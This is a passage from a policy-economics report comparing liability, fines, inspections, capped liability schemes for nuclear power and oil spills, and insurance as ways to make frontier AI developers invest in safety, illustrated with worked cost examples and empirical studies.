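But the tax doesn't depend on how safe the vaccine is. If a manufacturer spent $10 million to halve the number of injuries, it would still pay 75 cents. The tax works like the flat insurance premium in the earlier example, which gave the developer no reason to spend on safety. Manufacturers can still face some lawsuits over faulty production or inadequate warnings, but *Bruesewitz* held that the 1986 law bars claims that a vaccine's design should have been safer.

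Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has argued that the scheme removes manufacturers' incentive to make vaccines safe, according to Axios' *RFK Jr. targets vaccine makers' federal liability protections* (2025). Axios notes that he has repeatedly promoted the debunked idea that vaccines cause autism. He is right about the tax's effect on incentives, but liability is only one reason to make a vaccine safer, since manufacturers also need regulators' approval and doctors' trust.

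After 1986, vaccine manufacturers continued to make safety improvements and withdraw products without the threat of large lawsuits. In the 1990s, they replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that caused fewer side effects. In 1999, the maker of a new rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after government monitoring linked it to a bowel obstruction in infants. These examples can't show whether vaccines would have become even safer under the threat of large lawsuits, because no country or period with that threat was the same in every other respect.

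Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue more generally that product liability is often not worth its costs where market forces and regulation already give firms strong reasons to be careful. Their argument fits the vaccine case, but a similar liability shield would be riskier for a product that needs no regulatory approval and whose victims aren't its customers.

The law's effect on vaccine supply is clearer than its effect on safety, because manufacturers had begun to leave the market and the law removed the reason they gave for leaving. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, warned that making it easier to bring baseless claims in ordinary courts could force companies out of the business, according to Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025).

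The protection has also become less predictable. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* explains that Congress requires the programme to cover vaccines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends for routine use in children. After the agency shortened its list of routine vaccines, lawyers began to dispute whether the dropped vaccines were still covered. In Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*, a lawyer who represents injured patients says the government would have to use a formal rulemaking process to remove them from the programme. A company deciding whether to spend years developing a vaccine has to consider whether the programme will still protect it when the vaccine goes on sale.

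### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

Researchers can study hospital injuries and plane crashes because they happen often. Suppose five AI developers each release one model a year, and each model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. We would expect one catastrophe every 40 years. If a liability cap led developers to cut safety spending and this doubled the risk, we would expect one every 20 years. It could take many decades to tell these two rates apart, so a cap that doubled the risk might appear harmless for a long time.

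Evidence from smaller harms can help where the same precautions also prevent disasters. A developer that tests its models thoroughly to avoid lawsuits over bad medical advice may also discover behaviour that is more dangerous. But lawsuits over individual injuries give the developer little reason to build an emergency shutdown system that would matter only in a disaster. Even in hospitals, Zabinski and Black found a change in injuries but not in deaths.

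The sums also differ. The medical caps mostly limited payments of a few hundred thousand dollars, which insurance could cover, so we can learn little from them about a company that could owe more than it is worth. The Texas drillers are better evidence on that problem, although they were far smaller than AI developers.

In the studies of withdrawal, medical device companies cut back on new products in categories where lawsuits had occurred, and vaccine manufacturers left the market after a wave of claims. Both were responding to lawsuits that had already been filed. AI developers have never faced a lawsuit over a catastrophe, so they may respond too little to the threat of one until the first is filed, and then withdraw useful products.

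## Fixed fines and regular inspection

A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a safety rule even if no disaster or lawsuit follows. The developer weighs the cost of complying against the expected fine, *qF*, where *F* is the fine and *q* is now the chance that the regulator catches and penalises the violation.

A fine can be far smaller than the harm it is meant to prevent. If a developer that spends nothing on safety has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, its expected liability is $200 million, but 98% of the time it pays nothing. A $400 million fine with a 50% chance of detection has the same expected cost. The developer can be fined even if no accident happens, and many firms that couldn't pay for a $10 billion accident could pay $400 million.

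### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a rule requires the $50 million safety programme. A developer that faces no real risk of lawsuits, perhaps because victims could never trace the harm to it, would spend nothing without the rule. It complies only if *qF* is at least $50 million.

A developer that could lose $4 billion under strict liability already spends $20 million on safety. Raising this to the required $50 million would reduce its expected liability from $40 million to $20 million, so complying would add $10 million to its total costs. An expected fine of $10 million is therefore enough to induce it to comply.

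| What the developer could lose in a lawsuit | Safety spending without the rule | Fine needed if inspectors catch every violator | Fine needed if they catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $50m | $500m |
| $1bn | $0 | $35m | $350m |
| $4bn | $20m | $10m | $100m |
| $6bn or more | $50m | None | None |

If inspectors caught only one violator in a hundred, the fine for the developer in the first row would have to be $5 billion. The developer might not be able to pay that much, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem. Frequent inspection avoids this by keeping the necessary fine low enough for the developer to pay.

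### When the regulator chooses the wrong rule

A developer that faces only fines has no reason to do more than the rule requires. If the true harm from an accident were $200 billion, the $120 million programme would be best, but the developer would stop at the $50 million one. The total cost to society would then be $1.05 billion instead of $920 million. The fine would also make the developer buy a $50 million programme that did nothing to reduce the risk, if the rule required it.

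Even a well-informed regulator may have to set one rule for firms that pose different risks. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, studied a regulator that knows the average harm firms could do but not the harm each could do. Its single standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability varies with each firm's risk, but firms take too little care if they can't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

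Shavell shows that using both regulation and liability is often better than using either alone, and that the regulator should then usually set a lower standard than it would without liability. Suppose two developers have models that could each do $3 billion of harm, and two others have models that could each do $10 billion. The best safety spending is $20 million for each developer in the first pair and $50 million for each in the second. One developer in the second pair has only $1 billion to lose, while the other three developers have $8 billion each. The table assumes strict liability and fines large enough to make every developer comply.

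| Policy | Each of the two safer developers spends | Dangerous developer with $8bn spends | Dangerous developer with $1bn spends | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $20m | $50m | $0 | $400m |
| $20m rule alone | $20m | $20m | $20m | $340m |
| $50m rule alone | $50m | $50m | $50m | $330m |
| $50m rule and liability | $50m | $50m | $50m | $330m |
| $20m rule and liability | $20m | $50m | $20m | **$320m** |

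Without liability, the regulator should choose the $50 million rule, even though it makes the safer developers overspend. Adding liability lets the regulator lower the rule to $20 million, because the dangerous developer with $8 billion will still spend $50 million to protect its money. The rule is then needed only for the developer that has too little money for liability to motivate it.

Adding liability to a required standard of care helps only if firms expect to pay enough in damages. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability is $86.12 of care per firm. If each firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, and nearly all firms spend more than that on care. If each firm has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, no firm spends more than $86.12, so adding liability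 changes nothing.

Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm they cause, whether victims will sue and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers usually know their models better than regulators do, which favours liability. But a government might know things that developers don't, such as how foreign spies are using the developers' models. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell finds that the best safety standard is stricter if the regulator knows that the danger is greater than firms believe.

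### How a minimum rule affects an uncertain legal standard

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason for combining rules with lawsuits: firms don't know what courts will consider reasonable care. Their model assumes that no court will demand less care than the regulation does, so a minimum rule removes the possibility of a very lenient court, and firms take more care.

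In the flat legal climate described earlier, the developer spent only $20 million because spending more barely improved its odds in court. Under Kolstad and colleagues' formula, adding a statute that requires at least $20 million changes the developer's chance of liability after an accident to 100% if it spends exactly $20 million, 86% if it spends $50 million and 71% if it spends $70 million. Its expected costs are then $120 million, $93 million and $102 million respectively, so it spends $50 million, which is the best level, even though the statute requires only $20 million.

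This result assumes that the only uncertainty is how much care courts will require. A minimum rule would do little to settle whether a developer owes any duty to the victims of a user's crime, so its effect on AI developers would probably be weaker. Kolstad and colleagues also show that a minimum rule makes matters worse if firms already take too much care, and that even where it helps, the best minimum is below the ideal level of care.

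### Evidence from workplace inspections

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied random safety inspections of California workplaces in high-injury industries. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms, using data from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, employment and firm survival didn't change measurably.

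The researchers didn't have the list the inspectors had drawn the firms from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the evidence as moderate. The two groups did have similar injury trends before the inspections.

The same researchers later studied a true lottery that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, used to assign inspections. It covered 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Among workplaces that inspectors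 visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The smaller estimate of 0.8 covers a shorter period and does not adjust for the comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected later. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even 0.8 fewer injuries is a good return on the agency's spending, not counting what employers spent.

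These studies measure the whole effect of an inspection. An inspector may find a hazard that the manager missed, and the firm may fix it without thinking about fines. The results therefore support regular inspection more clearly than they support the theory that firms weigh *qF* against the cost of complying. The studies also leave out any effect on firms that only hear about another firm's inspection.

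### Publicity

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied those other firms. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A workplace fined slightly more than the cutoff got a press release, while one fined slightly less usually didn't. Since the fines were almost the same, comparing what happened around each kind of workplace separates the effect of publicity from that of the fine.

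A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method, but even 40 would be a large effect.

Employers seem to have feared their workers more than the public. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), compliance improved only where unions were strong. Few AI developers have unions, but they compete for scarce researchers, who could leave a company with a bad safety record. Journalists already cover these developers closely, though, so employees may learn less from an official announcement than workers at a poultry plant did.

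### Fines on paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined water pollution from 217 large pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the reports showed violations whether or not an inspector had visited. The study found no sign that mills were misreporting.

One additional fine against a mill reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they concluded that the regulator was willing to punish them too. The reputation effect fell from 64% in the first year to 27% in the second.

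The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Formal orders and notices that carried no financial penalty had no detectable effect. These results suggest that a regulator gains more by showing that it will impose fines than by raising them. However, violations were already uncommon, at just over 2% of plants in an average month, and regulators had rarely fined anyone. Firms that already expect a fine for every violation would learn little from another one.

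Weak enforcement may even backfire. Earnhart and Friesen (2014) studied 508 chemical plants in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*. They found that where enforcement was strong, making penalties likelier or larger reduced pollution, and likelihood had the greater effect. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either one was associated with more pollution. They suggest that a small threat can undermine managers' own wish to obey the law without giving them a strong financial reason to obey it instead.

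### Penalties that escalate

Regulators can also save their heaviest penalties for firms that don't fix a problem. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency labels some plants "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's 2018 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* describes a Texas oil refinery that got this label after a leak in 2011. Its fine for a minor release the next year was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

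*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what would happen if fines didn't escalate. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Keeping damage constant would require raising total fines by 519%. Escalation is effective because a plant can reduce its future fines by investing now, and the regulator seldom has to impose the heaviest fines.

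These figures come from simulations of how plants weigh costs over time, not from an experiment in which a regulator stopped escalating. They also concern plants that break rules repeatedly and remain open to be inspected again. Escalation gives a developer much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that its first serious violation could cause.

### Current fines for frontier developers

Three US states and the European Union have set fines that apply to frontier developers.

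| Law | What can lead to a fine | Maximum | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish required documents, making prohibited false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking one's own safety framework | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Breaking duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | January 2027 |
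| Illinois SB 315 | Breaking the Act's safety duties, which from 2028 include an annual independent audit | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Breaking the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, withholding information or refusing access to a model | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

Under California's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The section applies to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, as does Illinois's audit requirement, according to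 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Earlier proposals were much harsher. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, and SB 53 also started with a $10 million maximum, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law with an earlier design that set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing would have risked a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. With a 50% chance of detection, the maximum fine is just enough to make a developer with no exposure to lawsuits buy the $50 million programme.

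A $1 million fine is far too small. Even if detection were certain, it would change the decision only of a developer that could lose between $5.8 billion and $6 billion in a lawsuit. A developer with less at stake would save more than $1 million by refusing the programme, and one with more at stake would buy it anyway. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

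However, none of the state laws requires a $50 million programme. Filing an incident report costs little, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make a developer do it, unless the report would expose it to expensive lawsuits. The fine is weakest where a developer has promised costly tests in its safety framework and then wants to skip them. Its effect there depends largely on whether a court would treat ten skipped tests as one violation or ten. At New York's rates, the developer with $4 billion to lose would find it cheaper to comply only if it expected fines for at least four violations, and a developer with no exposure to lawsuits only if it expected fines for at least 18.

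Fining a developer for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A framework that commits to "appropriate testing" is harder to break than one that lists the tests. Liability could make specific promises matter more, because a victim's lawyer could use a broken promise as evidence of negligence.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million, which would justify the $50 million programme even if the chance of a maximum fine were only one in six. The European Commission has to consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted, so most fines would probably be below the maximum. As with the state laws, a developer can predict the maximum fine more easily than the actual fine.

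### Whether other measures make up for small fines

Supporters of the state laws can reply that the fine is only one consequence of a violation. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that New York is creating an office to register developers, charge them fees, issue rules and publish annual reports on AI safety risks. Illinois's auditors will look for violations that the state might miss. New York and Illinois also triple the maximum fine after a first violation.

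Audits raise the chance of detection, *q*, but the expected fine, *qF*, cannot exceed the fine itself, *F*. If an audit raised *q* from 10% to 100%, the expected fine for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $1 million, still a fiftieth of the cost of the programme. An audit could do more by finding a dangerous fault that the developer would want to fix anyway, as workplace inspections may do. Tripling the fine is a milder version of the escalating penalties that worked for air pollution, but the fine cannot rise above $3 million.

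The power to stop sales is a much stronger threat. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that earned $2 billion a year in the EU would lose about $55 million if its sales there stopped for ten days, more than the whole safety programme costs. The orders that had no detectable effect on paper mills were mostly administrative orders and notices of noncompliance, so they are weak evidence of how firms would respond to a threat to stop sales. But the Commission would have to convince developers that it was willing to withdraw a popular product, and the mills' response to fines suggests that firms judge a regulator mainly by what it has done recently.

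## Capped liability for nuclear accidents and oil spills

Fines and inspections don't determine who pays if a disaster happens anyway. For nuclear power and offshore oil, Congress made the operator liable to the public but capped what it could owe. The two caps work very differently, and only the nuclear one gives companies a direct financial stake in one another's safety.

### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a loss

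The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for nuclear accidents, which helped encourage private investment in nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Under the current system, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers offer. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 large US reactors share the excess equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this "retrospective premium" to $165.9 million and the total available to about $16.3 billion. Victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for more money, and the Act doesn't specify its source.

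| Harm to the public | Paid by the site's insurer | Charge per reactor | Total from 95 reactors | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | $400m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10bn | $500m | $100m | $9.5bn | $0 |
| $50bn | $500m | $165.9m | $15.8bn | $33.7bn |

The 2011 disaster at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion.

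Under a rule called channelling, the reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence or work out which company to sue.

An individual owner's maximum payment is far below $16.3 billion. In the $10 billion accident, the owner of a single reactor pays $100 million, or 1% of the harm. The owner can also spread a large charge over several years, because the Act limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year.

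Suppose this owner could reduce the probability of the accident by one in a thousand. Expected harm would fall by $10 million, but the owner's expected charges would fall by only $100,000. The owners of the other 94 reactors would together save $9.4 million. If the improvement cost $5 million, the charge would give the owner almost no reason to make it, but the other owners would have a strong reason to insist on it.

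An accident would also destroy the reactor and damage the owner's reputation. The economist Anthony Heyes expects these losses to be enormous but far smaller than the $100 billion of harm that a worst-case accident could do (*Regulation*, 2002).

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

Without a cap, nuclear plant owners would have to buy more insurance or risk losing more of their own money. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to estimate how much the cap saved them. They used the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss to fit a curve showing how likely losses of different sizes were. They then used the curve to value the losses above the cap.

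Dubin and Rothwell estimated that the liability cap subsidized each reactor by $60 million per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and by $22 million per year after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988. In a comment on their paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The later figure would then be $2.2 million to $5.5 million.

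Heyes has since called both sets of estimates, including his own, unreliable. The method assumes that insurers know the true probability of a disaster and set premiums to match, but he doubts that anybody knows it. He thought the true subsidy might be ten times his estimate.

Rothwell later concluded that the Act had provided no direct subsidy, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He argued that victims can collect more under the Act than from an ordinary company, which would go bankrupt. He was comparing the Act with liability limited by bankruptcy, whereas Heyes compares it with liability for the whole loss.

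The Price-Anderson Act can improve compensation for victims while weakening a reactor owner's own incentive to prevent an accident, so Rothwell's point about compensation doesn't show that the Act preserves that incentive. Suppose the owner of one reactor has $2 billion in assets and $500 million of insurance. Under ordinary liability, victims of a huge accident could collect $2.5 billion, including all the owner's assets. Under the Act, they could collect $16.3 billion, but the owner would pay only $165.9 million of it.

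### Why reactor owners monitor one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. US nuclear utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, the teams include staff from other companies, and their reports are confidential. If a plant doesn't fix its problems, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives.

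Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of the industry's transformation, describes this self-regulation as a surprising success.

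Insurance gives INPO some of its power. The heavy losses that Three Mile Island's owners themselves suffered led the industry to look for new insurance, according to an account from the time published by the National Academies. Utilities formed a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers costs such as replacement electricity after an accident. Because the policyholders own the insurer, one member's carelessness costs the others money. INPO's ratings affect premiums, and the nuclear advocate Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

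Devanney attributes INPO's creation to Price-Anderson, because the shared charge made the owners insure one another. The charge was probably only part of the reason. Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million in today's money, and the primary insurance covered them, so other owners paid no retrospective premium. Total liability was also capped at only $560 million at the time, which limited what each owner could have owed.

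Owners had much more to lose from the public's reaction. The accident effectively stopped construction of new US reactors for decades (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2011, *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*). INPO's founders believed that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. Owners can now be charged up to $165.9 million per reactor, which gives them a larger direct stake in one another's safety than they had in 1979.

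INPO's current efforts to recruit startups also suggest that reputation matters. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Commercial reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the retrospective charge, so an accident at one wouldn't trigger payments from the established owners. INPO still wants the startups to join, and one of its executives told Camacho that the whole industry is at risk if they don't.

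### Separating liability from licensing

Reactor owners also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets safety rules and inspects plants. Heyes argues that because the cap removes most of an owner's liability for a major accident, the public has to rely on the commission to stop owners from skimping on safety. Liability could still affect safety under a licensing system, because regulators can't make every decision. In a Canadian lawsuit over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro showed that the company had discretion over safety and considered cost when exercising it.

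US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal (2010). Utility officials give INPO much of the credit for this gain in reliability. But a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so owners have a reason to improve reliability even if they ignore the risk of a disaster. INPO's inspections, federal regulation and the shared charge also applied across the industry, so researchers can't isolate the effect of any one of them by comparing American plants.

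Congress removed all liability for nuclear accidents from the Department of Energy's contractors. The federal government covers everything they owe the public after an accident, up to $16.6 billion. Instead, the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowingly breaking nuclear safety rules.

### Oil spills and Deepwater Horizon

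Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company responsible for a spill is strictly liable for the cost of removing the oil and for damages, including lost income and harm to wildlife, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*. The Act caps damages but not removal costs. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) raised the cap for offshore facilities from the original $75 million to $167.8 million to keep up with inflation.

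Above the cap, a federal trust fund pays up to $1 billion per spill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*. A tax on each barrel of oil provides most of the money. Like the vaccine tax, this tax doesn't reward a company for being safer than its competitors.

The company loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the response, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service.

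On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began a spill of more than three million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama accused BP, which operated the well, of recklessness in a televised address, and BP set up a $20 billion compensation fund after negotiating with him. That October, BP waived the $75 million cap on its liability while denying gross negligence. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think political pressure and the threat to BP's reputation mattered more to the company than the usual legal and economic considerations.

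A federal court found BP grossly negligent in September 2014, more than four years after the spill (Snyder, 2014, *BP found to be grossly negligent in 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill*). In 2015 BP agreed to a $20.8 billion civil settlement with the federal government, five states and local governments. The settlement included a $5.5 billion civil penalty and $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*. BP had separately received a $4 billion criminal sentence.

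The full cost took even longer to become clear. In July 2016 BP (2016) announced that it could now reliably estimate its remaining liabilities, and put the total cost at $61.6 billion before tax. Eighteen months later it raised the total to about $65 billion because recently resolved claims had cost about seven times as much as it expected, according to Bousso's *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*. BP paid another $1.2 billion towards the settlement in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

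The natural resource damages in the settlement, which the cap would have limited, were 108 times the cap. The $65 billion total is almost 870 times the cap, but that comparison is less fair because the total includes clean-up costs and penalties that the cap never covered.

### A cap that can fail

A cap with exceptions gives a firm different incentives from a fixed one. Suppose the AI developer in the running example could pay for the whole $10 billion accident but has a $1 billion cap. If the cap fails, it pays the full $10 billion. The table assumes strict liability and shows how its choice depends on when courts set the cap aside. (The $70 million and $120 million programmes are never the cheapest.)

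| When the cap fails after an accident | Firm's cost if it spends $0 | If it spends $20m | If it spends $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | **$20m** | $30m | $55m |
| Only if the developer spent nothing | $200m | **$30m** | $55m |
| Half the time, whatever it spent | $110m | **$75m** | $77.5m |
| Always at $0, half the time at $20m, one time in ten at $50m | $200m | $75m | **$59.5m** |

The exception can restore much of the incentive that the cap removes. If courts set the cap aside only for extreme carelessness, the developer spends just enough to avoid that finding. If more care steadily improves the developer's chance of keeping the cap, it can lead the developer to spend the right amount. If care doesn't affect that chance, a 50% chance of losing the cap works like a fixed cap of $5.5 billion.

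Oil companies may be closest to this last situation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser warn that jurors could infer gross negligence from the size of a spill. The exception for breaking a safety rule also makes the cap less certain, because a drilling company must follow many rules and investigators will look hard for violations after a disaster. The cap is therefore least predictable for the largest spills, where it would save the company the most money. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest that after BP's experience, firms might not expect the cap to hold for a major spill.

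Price-Anderson has no comparable exception for gross negligence. Reactor owners can therefore predict their maximum liability to the public much more accurately, but the limit protects careless owners as well as careful ones.

A smaller oil company might have gone bankrupt long before paying $65 billion, with or without a cap. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, the government could not require offshore operators to show that they could pay more than $150 million. Removing the cap without raising that requirement could therefore attract small firms that had little to lose. Fines were too small to substitute for liability, since the Department of the Interior imposed only about $2.1 million in penalties in 2010.

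### Two-tier liability

Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose replacing the cap on liability for oil spills with a two-tier system. The company that owns the drilling lease would be strictly liable for all direct harm from a spill, up to the most it could pay. To drill in deep water in the Gulf, it might have to show that it could pay $20 billion through its own assets, insurance and agreements with its contractors. It would also pay an annual tax equal to the expected harm beyond that amount.

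In their illustration, a well has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a spill that does more than $20 billion of harm, and such a spill would do $50 billion on average. The company could pay the first $20 billion, so the tax covers the remaining $30 billion:

*(1/1,000) × ($50 billion − $20 billion) = $30 million a year*

Viscusi and Zeckhauser's proposal makes one company responsible because that company can supervise its contractors and decide by contract what they owe it. A presidential commission found that BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the contractor Halliburton all made serious mistakes in the Deepwater Horizon spill, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser think a court could never have divided the blame accurately. They would also abolish punitive damages for oil spills, because a company can't hide a large spill.

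Under strict liability alone, an AI developer with only $4 billion would spend $20 million on safety because it can't lose more than it has. A tax equal to the expected value of the other $6 billion of harm would be $120 million if the developer spent nothing on safety, $60 million if it spent $20 million and $30 million if it spent $50 million. With the tax, its total costs would be $200 million, $120 million and $100 million respectively, the same as society's, so it would spend $50 million.

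The tax, like an insurance premium, encourages care only if it falls as the developer becomes safer. The government therefore has to observe what the developer does and estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk.

The government's estimates don't have to be exact. In this example, the developer still chooses $50 million if the estimated probabilities are all between about a third and six times the true figures. That range is wide, but a regulator's estimates could still fall outside it when nobody has observed the kind of accident in question.

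Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge this weakness, so they make liability after the event the core of their scheme. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because the worst disaster is often several times larger than the second worst. In 2002 Fukushima's owner raised its estimate of the largest possible tsunami there to between 17.7 and 18.7 feet, but the one that struck in 2011 was 47 feet high.

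### What AI regulation could copy

The retrospective charge may be the easiest feature to adapt to AI, because the government would only need to know how much harm an accident had done. Like the retrospective charge, Trout's proposed mutual insurer would give developers a stake in one another's safety, as would proposals for developers to share any liability beyond what one of them can pay.

Because there are so few frontier developers, each would owe a larger share of the pool than a reactor owner does. If five developers shared the $9.5 billion from the earlier example, each would owe $1.9 billion instead of $100 million. The developer that caused the accident would bear about a fifth of the harm rather than a hundredth. But the pool would be fragile, because one bankruptcy would remove a fifth of its members, and a disaster could reduce the value of all five companies just when they had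 to pay.

Peer inspection would also be harder for AI developers than for nuclear utilities. Developers would help their direct rivals more by revealing how they train and protect their models than utilities would by sharing operating experience. Reactor owners also benefit from safety improvements every year through fewer shutdowns. An AI developer might see no such return on a safeguard against a rare catastrophe, so its peers would have to press it to spend money it would probably never recover.

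Channelling, which makes the developer solely liable, suits an AI developer that runs its model on its own computers, because it can monitor customers and cut off dangerous ones. It suits a developer that publishes its model's weights much less well, because anyone can then run and modify the model without the developer's knowledge. Channelling would also give companies that build products on the developer's models less reason to be careful, unless their contracts made them reimburse the developer for the cost of their mistakes.

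Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument against punitive damages doesn't apply to every AI accident either. Investigators can trace an oil spill to a well, but they may never discover which model helped a criminal write a computer worm.

Of the nuclear system's features, the liability cap would be the riskiest to copy on its own. No agency licenses and inspects AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does reactors, and developers have no counterpart to INPO that has decades of experience and influences their insurance. A low cap would therefore give developers the protection that reactor owners have, with much less of the supervision that limits the cap's effect on safety.

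## How insurance turns uncertain liability into a price

A developer can also limit its exposure by buying insurance. It pays a premium known in advance, and the insurer covers losses that will probably be zero but could reach billions of dollars. As with compulsory insurance, the effect on safety depends mainly on whether the premium falls when the developer becomes safer.

### How the premium affects care

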